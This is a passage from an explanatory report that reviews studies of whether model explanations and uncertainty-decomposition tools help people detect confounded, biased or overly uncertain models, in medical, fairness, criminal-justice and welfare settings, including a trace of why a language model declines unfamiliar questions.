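
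### Two hundred people decide whether to deploy

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw the output of one interpretation tool. The researchers warned one group explicitly about possible confounding features and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

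| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, forewarned | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, forewarned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept directions | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who were not warned beforehand, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so Adebayo and colleagues reasonably do not count it as a rejection. Only participants who were warned and saw concept directions gave a lower median rating, 2.

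The results are slightly better for explanations than that suggests. Among people who received no warning, heat maps and concept directions left the typical rating of the sound model at 4 and lowered that of the faulty one to 3. A deployer who used a model only if the typical reviewer gave it a 4 would have made the right decision about both. With influential training examples, the same rule would have rejected both models, because those explanations also lowered the rating of the sound one.

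A warning didn't help people who saw only predictions. Their median was higher for the faulty model (4) than for the sound one (3), when it should have been lower. The warning was probably more useful with concept directions because they give a score for a named concept, so someone told to watch for a tag can look up the score for "tag". With a heat map, the viewer has to decide whether a bright patch in the corner matters.

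Several differences could explain why the students rejected the wolf classifier so much more decisively. Snow covers a large area and is easy to name. Both of the classifier's mistakes suggested that it relied on snow, and they may have influenced the students as much as the explanations did. The researchers also asked the students how the classifier told the animals apart, which invites anyone who has taken a machine-learning course to look for a trick. In the later study, 52 of the 200 participants had no familiarity with machine learning. The students were in effect forewarned, but this can't be the whole explanation, because forewarned participants who saw heat maps in the later study still gave the faulty model a 3.

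### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the tools reveal more than Adebayo's measures suggest. They first tested the measures on artificial heat maps. One set was ideal, marking a planted stripe whenever the model relied on it, and another was noise. On the measure for unknown faults, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure doesn't distinguish a perfect tool from a useless one and is a poor basis for concluding that a tool fails.

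Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a machine-learning classifier. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes, then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each to predict whether an explanation came from a faulty model. They tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The classifier's accuracy is the explanation tool's score, so a tool that reveals nothing about the fault gets 0.5.

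Every tool beat 0.5. On one collection of images, heat maps scored 0.80 for a planted square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise across the whole picture. On another, they scored at least 0.99 for all three. On this second collection, the classifier identified the faulty models at least 98% of the time even from heat maps of images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class unrelated to it. A person would see nothing suspicious in those heat maps. A planted fault apparently changes how a model processes every image, including those unrelated to the fault.

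This is good evidence that explanations contain information people miss. It is weaker evidence for the claim in Cardozo and colleagues' subtitle, that the tools can detect unknown faults, because their classifier learned from dozens of models with the same planted feature as the ones in the test. A hospital would already have to know about its tag to train 70 models to rely on it. The classifier also doesn't identify which feature is at fault, so somebody would still have to find it before repairing the model. Zhong and colleagues came closer to a deployer's situation by having a second AI system read the output of interpretation tools without such training, and they found smaller gains.

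### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

Most doctors who use a diagnostic model see its advice on one patient at a time and never rate the model for deployment. Explanations are meant to help them ignore bad advice. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI to make its logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. They also describe a test of this idea that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2023.

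The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients they also saw ratings from a reasonably accurate model, and for others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants saw heat maps along with the ratings.

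| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased model did a lot of harm, and the heat maps did little to prevent it. They recovered 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a fairly useful gain. Heat maps also added 1.5 points with the standard model. If they had specifically helped clinicians recognise bad advice, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased model.

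In this experiment, the explanations showed the fault. The heat maps for the model that relied on age highlighted areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. To recognize the fault, though, a clinician had to see the highlighted bone, think of its density, connect that with the patient's age and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour similarly says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A sentence such as "this model rates patients over 80 as more likely to have pneumonia" might have worked better, but someone would have to discover the fault before writing it.

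Smaller studies suggest that explanations often change doctors' decisions very little, even when the model is not deliberately biased. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions, so a hospital that evaluates a tool by asking staff whether they like it may not learn whether its explanations affect decisions.

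*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

The kind of explanation may matter when a model is wrong. On two prediction tasks in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people who saw feature-based explanations of wrong answers did worse than people with no AI, while people who saw examples kept their accuracy. The result for examples is more encouraging than the dog-breed result for influential training examples, but the two studies tested different things. Examples might help someone judge a single answer without helping them judge the whole model.

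### Unfair decisions

Whether an explanation helps people recognise unfairness depends on what they already believe. In *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), people judged an algorithm's fairness using several styles of explanation. Explanations that showed how sensitive the decision was to a feature were the most effective at exposing that feature's unfair effect, but only for people who already thought using the feature was unfair.

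Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people react to such explanations without getting better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. They asked 600 people to decide whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers, and showed an AI recommendation with each of the 14 biographies. The AI was right about eight of them. Its six mistakes all followed stereotypes, as it labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

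One group of participants saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", another saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband", and a third saw no explanations. The highlights came from two real models with separate vocabularies, but the researchers chose biographies on which the models agreed, so the first two groups received identical recommendations.

The group that saw gendered words considered the AI less fair, rating it 2.54 out of 5 on average, against 3.53 for the group that saw job-related words. It also overrode the AI more often. *When Should Humans Override AI?* by Gallaga puts the difference at 4.5 percentage points. But the extra overrides were as likely to reverse a correct recommendation as a wrong one. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could easily be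 due to chance.

Highlighting gendered words made the decisions more equal. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered words highlighted, the gap fell to 9.7 points, because people made fewer mistakes about women and more about men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. The second result should worry deployers more, because the recommendations were just as skewed in both groups, but the innocent-looking explanations made people more willing to accept them. A vendor could therefore get a biased model through review by making its explanations look relevant.

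Explanations of real models often look innocent even when nobody intends to deceive, because the models rely on a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) compared direct use of a protected feature with use of a proxy, in a study where 350 people predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers added made-up genders and universities to real loan records and trained models to favour men. One model used gender directly, while others used the applicant's university and counted a women's college against the applicant. Among the applicants shown to participants, the AI predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

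Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed. People were more likely to notice that the model was unfair when a bar was labelled "gender", but when the bar was labelled "university", the chart didn't change how fair they thought the model was. In both cases, people who saw the chart made less equal decisions than people who didn't, because they accepted fewer women.

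People who could see that the model was unfair still followed it more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped them rationalise the predictions, and the participants' written comments support this. One who saw the chart wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college". Another, after learning that the model was biased, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". In every condition, though, people's decisions were more equal than the AI's, so the explanations did not destroy their judgement entirely.

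After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them that the model was biased against women, and told some of them which universities women mostly attended. Participants then judged ten more. For the university model, this disclosure made decisions more equal among people who had the chart, but lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point. Without the chart, the disclosure led people who learned about the universities to call the model unfair, but did not significantly change their decisions. People given both the chart and the disclosure made decisions no more equal than people given neither, so the disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm the chart had caused.

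*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result with a chart showing how strongly the AI favours one ethnic group and how much each feature contributes to that bias. Forty-eight people made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with both the recommendations and the chart, in varying order. The researchers measured the gap between each person's accuracy for Black and white candidates, and found it was smallest with the chart.

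The number of decisions could explain most of this. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who flipped a coin for every case would be unbiased but would still show an average gap of 27 points over 8 decisions, because each group contains only four candidates.

| Condition | Decisions | Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | Gap expected from coin flips |
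|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27.3 points |
| With AI recommendations | 16 | 16.7 points | 19.6 points |
| With recommendations and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues report that they checked for this problem with a simulation and found no significant effect. The coin-flip figures suggest otherwise, especially as participants were right only about 60% of the time in every condition. The charts also contained random numbers, and the recommendations were balanced between the groups, so participants had no real bias to correct. A better test would use a biased model and give every condition the same number of decisions.

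## When a model's uncertainty is unacceptable, and how its source is found

The explanations in those studies concerned a model's answers, but a model can also be unfit because it is too unsure of them. If a model outputs "pneumonia, 55%" for most of a hospital's patients, the hospital learns very little, even if the model does not rely on hospital tags and treats men and women alike. The remedy depends on where the uncertainty comes from, which several interpretation tools are meant to trace.

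### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data. If two patients have identical X-rays and only one has pneumonia, no model can tell from the X-rays which one has it, and training on more X-rays won't help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data. A model trained only on adults' X-rays may be uncertain about a child's, and training it on children's X-rays would help.

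The usual way to separate the two is to train an ensemble, which is a set of models that differ only in their random starting points or in the sample of data they learn from. A cheaper substitute, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with random parts switched off. Uncertainty is then measurable as entropy, H(*p*) = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the possible answers. With logarithms to base 2, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain one has 0. The total splits into two parts:

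H(average prediction) = average of the models' own entropies + mutual information

The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the prediction depends on the choice of model. Suppose two models each give a patient a 50% chance of pneumonia. The total uncertainty and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. For another patient, one model gives 99% and the other 1%. The average prediction is again 50% and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so 0.92 bits are epistemic.

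This split can't reveal a fault that all the models share. If every model in the ensemble relies on the hospital tag, their predictions for a tagged patient with healthy lungs will be nearly the same, so the epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero.

The way a developer trains a model can also make it harder to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones, which should raise only aleatoric uncertainty. In networks trained from start to finish to represent uncertainty, a 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty came with a change of less than 0.05% in epistemic uncertainty. In pretrained networks with an uncertainty-aware final layer added, the change was between 0.7% and 2%. Many developers adapt existing networks like this, as the builders of the Mount Sinai hip-fracture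 model did. A deployer of such a model could therefore pay for more data when the problem is bad labels.

### Too uncertain for the stakes, or wrong about how uncertain it is

A deployer may object to a model's uncertainty for any of four reasons: it is too large for the stakes, the model's estimate of it is wrong, it mostly affects one group of people, or it makes individual decisions arbitrary.

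Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, uses the stakes to set how uncertain a prediction can be before a person should decide instead. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and referring the case to a person has a loss of *c*. If the model's most likely answer has probability *p*, acting on it has an average loss of 1 − *p*, because the answer is wrong that often. Referral has the smaller loss when *c* is less than 1 − *p*, so the deployer should refer whenever *p* < 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.9, and a prediction at 0.85 goes to a doctor. For a hundred such predictions, the expected loss would be 15 if the hospital acted on them and 10 if it referred them.

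The loss from referring a case to a person has to include the person's mistakes. The neurosurgeons in the brain-scan study were right 82.5% of the time without AI. If they did no better on the referred cases, the loss from referral would be at least 0.175, the cut-off would fall to 0.825 or lower, and the hospital should act on the prediction at 0.85.

Chow's rule in this form also assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose instead that missing a case of pneumonia has a loss of 1, treating a healthy patient has a loss of 0.2, and referral still has a loss of 0.1. Sending the patient home then has the lowest expected loss when the probability of pneumonia is below 10%, and treatment has the lowest when it is above 50%. Only patients in between should see a doctor first. At 60% the hospital should treat, although the model's top probability is well below 0.9.

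None of this works unless the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 90% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 90% are correct. Suppose a model gives a probability of 92% to its predictions for 200 patients, but only 160 of them are correct. Under Chow's rule, the hospital would act on all 200 predictions, for a total loss of 40, when referring the patients would have led to a loss of 20.

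Calibration is necessary here but not sufficient. About 3% of the Mount Sinai hip X-rays showed a fracture, so a model that gave every patient a 3% chance would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which patients had one. A model can also be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident for a particular group.

### Decisions that depend on the draw

A decision is arbitrary if an equally good model would have made it differently. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, used COMPAS, a widely used set of US criminal records, to train 100 simple models to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They trained every model the same way, but on a different random sample of the records. All 100 models predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split about evenly on another, so the prediction for that defendant depended on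 which model a court happened to use.

Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a person. If *B*₀ of the *B* models give one answer and *B*₁ give the other, it is

1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

With 100 models, a unanimous decision scores 1, an 80–20 split scores 0.68 and an even split scores 0.49.

They then trained 101 random forests, a more flexible kind of model, on the same records. About half of the defendants scored below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, no better than a coin toss. On average, though, the models' error rates differed little between racial groups, so a court that checked only those rates would have missed this disagreement.

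Arbitrariness can also differ between groups. On COMPAS, it was almost the same for every racial group. On Old Adult, another standard dataset, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

Neither calibration nor the entropy split reliably detects this problem. Calibration compares one model's probabilities with the outcomes, so it doesn't measure what other models would have predicted. The entropy split compares models, but by their probabilities rather than their decisions. If one model gives 49% and another gives 51%, the epistemic uncertainty is only about 0.0003 bits, but with a cut-off at 50% the two models decide the case in opposite ways.

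A defendant could object that their prediction depended on which other people's records happened to enter the training sample. A court that uses a single model treats identical cases identically, and two judges might disagree as well. These points address consistency within one court, but they are a weaker answer to the defendant's objection.

Cooper and colleagues propose letting many models vote and abstaining when they disagree too much. They report that this improves accuracy as well as consistency. Some of that gain is automatic, because the hardest cases drop out. Abstaining can also create a lot of work for people, since a cut-off of 0.7 on the random forests would send them about half of the defendants' cases.

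### The smallest change that would make the model certain

A counterfactual explanation can address a model's uncertainty as well as its answers. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, introduced a tool that looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain about it. CLUE uses a second network, a generator, which turns a short list of numbers *z* into a realistic input *x*(*z*). It starts from the *z* that its encoder assigns to the original case, *x*₀, and adjusts *z* in small steps to minimise

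H(*y* | *x*(*z*)) + *d*(*x*(*z*), *x*₀).

Here H is the model's uncertainty about the generated input and *d* is its distance from the original. The generator keeps the change realistic, so the result is not just noise. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, CLUE redrew the lower part, which showed the viewer that the ambiguity was there.

Antorán and colleagues tested the tool on graduate students in machine learning, using law-school admissions data and COMPAS. Each question showed one case the model was uncertain about and a similar case it was certain about. The student then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third case. Ten students answered 18 questions in each version of the study, and the versions differed only in where the "certain" case came from.

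| Source of the "certain" case | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Chosen by other people | 62.2% |
| Picked at random | 61.7% |
| One step along the gradient of the uncertainty | 52.8% |

This is a large advantage for CLUE, and the gradient did barely better than chance. But the students only had to predict when the model would be uncertain, not explain why or choose the right remedy. The data were also simple, with at most seven features per person.

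CLUE's explanations depend on its generator. Antorán and colleagues found that when the generator was too simple, just passing a digit through it removed much of the model's uncertainty, because the generator removed unusual details. The explanation then highlighted whatever details the generator could not reproduce, whether or not they had made the model uncertain.

A single CLUE can also mislead readers into thinking it is the only explanation. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) shows a digit that could become either a clear 7 or a clear 9. Its method searches from many starting points within a fixed distance of the original and favours explanations that differ from one another. A group version learns one shift that turns a whole class of uncertain inputs into certain ones. This version is more useful to a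 deployer, who has to judge the model and not just one case.

### Where an ensemble disagrees

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) traces uncertainty by comparing explanations across an ensemble. The method runs an ordinary feature attribution on each model and calculates how much each feature's score varies from model to model. Suppose three models rate a patient's risk of pneumonia from a shadow on the lung and a pacemaker, which few patients in the training data had. If the models give the shadow similar scores but the pacemaker very different ones, the method identifies the pacemaker as the main source of uncertainty.

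| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the shadow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Contribution of the pacemaker | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Output | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

All of the disagreement among the models comes from the pacemaker. A hospital that saw this would look for more X-rays of patients with pacemakers. An ordinary attribution, averaged over the models, would instead highlight the shadow, which contributes most to the output but causes none of the disagreement.

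The full method also records how the scores of each pair of features vary together, which matters when disagreements cancel out. Suppose the models disagree about a third feature by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so that it contributes 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The three outputs are then identical, and there is no uncertainty to explain. Each feature's variance is still 0.06, but the covariance between them contributes −0.12, so the total is zero. The variances alone would suggest two sources of uncertainty in a prediction on which the models agree.

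The simpler summary, which uses only the variances, still did better in tests. Bley and colleagues replaced features one at a time, starting with the one assigned the most uncertainty, and recorded how fast the uncertainty fell. Averaged over seven datasets, the area under the curve was 0.269 with variances alone and 0.284 with the covariances divided among the features (lower is better). Applying the same attribution method directly to the ensemble's uncertainty gave 0.288, so comparing explanations helped only slightly.

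In their best demonstration, the researchers knew the source of the uncertainty. They removed every picture of a person wearing glasses from a set of celebrity photographs and trained five networks to classify the remaining faces as male or female. When the networks were then given faces with glasses, the heat maps of their uncertainty highlighted the glasses. After further training on the missing pictures, the glasses accounted for much less of the uncertainty, and accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. The same procedure with hats raised accuracy from 98.0% to 98.3%. The test favoured the method because the researchers examined the 100 pictures whose uncertainty had fallen most after the extra training. It shows that the tool can find a gap in the training data, but not how often it would do so.

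In another case, the source was a combination of features. An ensemble that predicted German electricity prices was very uncertain during a storm in February 2020. The explanation attributed this to high wind and solar output together with low demand, especially around midnight. Bley and colleagues then checked the whole month and found that uncertainty rose whenever demand minus renewable output was low. They suggest that prices themselves are more erratic at such times, because operators of fossil-fuel plants would rather sell at a loss than shut down. A trader could avoid relying on the forecasts when that difference is small.

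### Dividing up the entropy

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, apply the Shapley value to the entropy of the prediction instead of the prediction itself, so each feature gets a score in bits for how much it raises or lowers the uncertainty. This score can identify features that affect only the spread of the outcomes, which ordinary Shapley values miss. For example, if income predicts the size of a debt and type of employment predicts only how variable that debt is, type of employment gets an ordinary Shapley value of zero.

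This method suits a buyer who can see only a model's outputs, because calculating the total entropy requires only the probabilities. Separating the aleatoric from the epistemic part still requires an ensemble. With 40 features there are more than 500 billion combinations to consider, so the software has to work from a sample.

Watson and colleagues scored how much each feature contributed to a model's uncertainty. When they added a little noise to one feature in each of four test sets, the scores identified the altered feature every time. Deployers often have a similar problem, such as a miscalibrated blood-pressure monitor that makes a model uncertain about one ward. The researchers also tested, in a simulation with ten features, whether the scores ranked features that affected the uncertainty above those that did not. With half of the data missing, the ranking's AUC was 0.682, which is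 better than guessing but a weak basis for deciding which measurement to buy.

All of these tools show which part of the input causes the uncertainty. Toure and Stephens ask which of the possible answers the model is uncertain about. Doubt between two harmless conditions matters much less than doubt between a harmless one and one that can blind the patient. They run the model many times and, for each class *k*, divide the variance of its probability by twice its mean:

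*C*ₖ = Var(*p*ₖ) / (2 × mean of *p*ₖ)

The sum of these scores over the classes approximates the total epistemic uncertainty. The division corrects for small probabilities having little room to vary. Suppose the probability of "healthy" averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and that of "severe disease" averages 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.05. "Healthy" has the larger variance, 0.0064 against 0.0025. But its score is 0.005, and the score for "severe disease" is 0.021, about four times as high.

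They tested this on retinal photographs from diabetic patients. Each case had one of four grades, and the two most serious required treatment. The model kept 80% of the cases and referred the other 20% to a doctor. The table shows how many of the serious cases it kept were wrongly classed as safe.

| What decided which cases went to a doctor | Serious cases missed, among those the model kept |
|---|---|
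| Lowest top probability | 43.9% |
| Highest total entropy | 40.1% |
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 33.9% |
| Highest epistemic uncertainty about a serious grade | 30.2% |

Chow's rule, which refers the cases with the lowest top probability when all errors are equally bad, did worst of the four policies. Basing referral specifically on the serious grades did best. But a model that misses 30% of the serious cases it does not refer is hard to defend under any of these policies, and the hospital would have to refer many more patients or reject the model.

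Splitting the uncertainty by class also distinguished errors with similar total uncertainty. Total epistemic uncertainty averaged 0.024 when the model mistook the most serious grade for a healthy eye, and 0.027 when it mistook it for the second most serious grade. In the dangerous mistakes, the uncertainty was concentrated on the second most serious grade, while in the milder ones it was higher for the healthy grade.

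The class score's advantage depended on how the model estimated its uncertainty. With Monte Carlo dropout, the class score was hardly better than epistemic uncertainty over the full range of referral rates, while a more complicated score based on trade-offs between safe and serious grades did much better. A hospital would have to compare the scores on its own model and patients before choosing one.

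### From source to remedy

In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recommend collecting more labelled data from regions where epistemic uncertainty is high, and adding features or using a more flexible model where aleatoric uncertainty is high. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of measurements. For example, two patients with identical X-rays may have different blood tests, so adding those results could help a model distinguish them.

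| What the deployer finds | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A feature that was rare in training causes epistemic uncertainty | Glasses in the celebrity photographs | Collect labelled examples with that feature |
| The available features can't separate the answers | Identical X-rays, different diagnoses | Add a measurement |
| The inputs are of a kind the model was never meant for | Newborns, for a model of other intensive-care patients | Restrict the inputs the model accepts |
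| The model is unsure about a minority of cases, and a person does better on them | A prediction at 0.85 when referral costs 0.1 | Abstain on those cases |
| Similar models disagree about individual people | Defendants on whom the forests split evenly | Let many models vote, and abstain when they disagree |
| The probabilities are wrong | 92% confidence, 80% accuracy | Correct them on fresh data before setting any cut-off |
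| Serious errors remain at any affordable rate of referral | 30% of serious eye disease missed | Reject the model |

The newborns come from another experiment by Toure and Stephens, who trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care and then gave it newborns' records. Epistemic uncertainty summed over both outcomes separated newborns from other patients with an AUC of 0.815. Uncertainty about death alone reached only 0.740, although this kind of separation was the single-outcome score's strength in the retina study. A deployer that wants to screen out unfamiliar patients should therefore use the sum. Many newborns would still get through, so checking the patient's age would be safer.

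Collecting data is expensive, and the split between the two kinds of uncertainty is unreliable in adapted networks, so a deployer should test the diagnosis first. It can label a small batch of cases that have the suspected feature, retrain the model and check whether the uncertainty falls, as it did for the glasses. If the uncertainty doesn't fall, the feature was probably not the source or the uncertainty was not epistemic.

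### How reliable these explanations are

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, compared versions of Bley's method that started from different attribution methods. They used two datasets, one of wines with 11 chemical measurements and one of handwritten digits. They ran each version repeatedly on the same wine and measured how consistently it ranked the features, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Methods based on gradients or on passing the output back through the network scored between 0.96 and 0.98. LIME scored about 0.12 and SHAP about 0.01, so their rankings were close to random.

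They also set one measurement at a time to an extreme value, which should move that measurement up the ranking of causes. With the gradient-based methods, the average improvement was about 0.7, equivalent to moving from tenth place to third. With SHAP and LIME, it tended to move down.

Bley's method treats any variation between explanations as disagreement between models. The versions of SHAP and LIME in this comparison sample at random, so their explanations vary even when the models agree, and the method counts that noise as uncertainty. A deployer using Bley's method should choose an attribution method that gives the same result every time. These results are not evidence against SHAP in general, or against the entropy-based scores of Watson and colleagues, which Schiller and colleagues did not test.

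The evaluation gives less reason for confidence in the field as a whole. On the digits, every method ranked the altered patches lower than before, including the methods that had done well on wine. Two measures of whether a method attributes uncertainty to the right features were almost uncorrelated. Schiller and colleagues rightly present the work as an illustration of how to evaluate these tools, since it covers only two datasets and 100 cases per round of testing.

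The ordinary explanations that deployers use to look for confounding features also tend to be less stable when the model is uncertain. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, added noise to the inputs of random forests and checked whether SHAP still ranked the features in a similar order. They called an explanation stable if the two rankings agreed on the order of at least 85% of feature pairs. When they set aside the half of the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, most of the remaining explanations were stable.

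| Dataset | Stable explanations, all cases | Stable explanations, less uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% |

The comparison mixes ten levels of noise. Heavy noise both raises uncertainty and makes explanations less stable, so part of the improvement may come from filtering out the noisiest inputs. But even when the researchers kept the noise constant, the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty had much less stable explanations than the rest. The filter was least effective on the wine data, where subjective quality ratings make the model's predictions somewhat uncertain for all inputs.

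Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that explanations of uncertain cases are less faithful, because removing the top-ranked features changed those predictions less. This evidence is weaker because they measured the change in log odds, and a confident prediction has further to fall on that scale than one near 50%.

Zhu and colleagues propose withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high and telling the user that the model lacks training for such a case. In their example from a dataset of glass samples, the sample with the highest epistemic uncertainty lay far from all of the training data on the two features that SHAP ranked as most important. A user would learn little about glass from an explanation of the model's prediction for such a sample.

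Cases from another hospital are the best test of whether a model relies on a confounding feature such as a tag, but the model's epistemic uncertainty on these cases is likely to be high and its heat maps unstable. For these cases, a deployer should give more weight to covering the tag and counting how many diagnoses change than to any single heat map.

### When a language model does not know the answer

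The entropy of a language model's next-word prediction is a poor guide to whether the model can answer a question correctly. Entropy can be high just because the same answer could be worded in several ways, and low entropy doesn't rule out a factual error. Researchers have therefore looked for a better signal inside the model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, examines why Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, declines to answer some questions. The researchers split the model's activations into features and traced how these affected one another. One group of features, active by default, pushed the model towards saying that it could not answer. Features that respond to familiar names suppressed this group. When asked which sport Michael Jordan played, the model answered because the familiar name switched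 off the default. When the researchers used an invented name, Michael Batkin, the default stayed on and the model declined.

The researchers then used steering to check whether the model relied on this signal. When they activated the features for a known answer, the model made up a sport for Batkin. This is stronger evidence than a probe would give. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether an answer will be right, so it can show that the model encodes this information but not that it relies on it.

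The same mechanism can explain some wrong guesses. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that he had not written. It recognised his name, which apparently suppressed its tendency to decline, even though it couldn't identify a paper he had written. These traces cover a few questions in one model, so they don't show how common such errors are. They do suggest that a deployer checking whether a model abstains should ask for obscure facts about famous people, because a model can pass a test on invented names and still guess about real ones.

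## What an explanation can and cannot show about unfair decisions

A model that abstains when it should can still be unfair in three ways. It may use a protected attribute, such as race or sex, that law or policy bars from the decision. It may use a proxy for such an attribute. Or its mistakes may affect one group more than another.

An explanation gives direct evidence about whether a model uses a protected attribute such as race. It can also show that the model relies on a possible proxy for race, but data about people is needed to show how closely that feature tracks race. An explanation can't establish whether the model's mistakes affect some groups more than others. That requires finding out which decisions were wrong and counting them by group.

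### A readable model with no protected attributes

Amsterdam spent several years building Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. An investigator could demand an applicant's bank statements, summon them to a meeting or visit their home, so a wrong flag did harm even though a person made the final decision. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city chose an explainable model over more opaque ones. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which has a separate curve for each feature.

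Smart Check scored applications on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city deliberately left out gender, nationality and age. It also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. Anyone who read the list could quickly rule out the direct use of a protected attribute. This check is easy only when the inputs are a short list of named fields. A language model that reads an applicant's letter, for example, may infer their sex from a first name.

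The curves were less useful for finding proxies. A reader could see how much an extra address changed the score, but not whether people without Dutch nationality had more addresses on file. The curves also could not show how often the model was wrong about each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives those error rates for the first version of the model. In the table, "innocent" means that the application did not need investigating.

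| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged people, among all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Flagged people, among the innocent | 43.88% | 25.86% |
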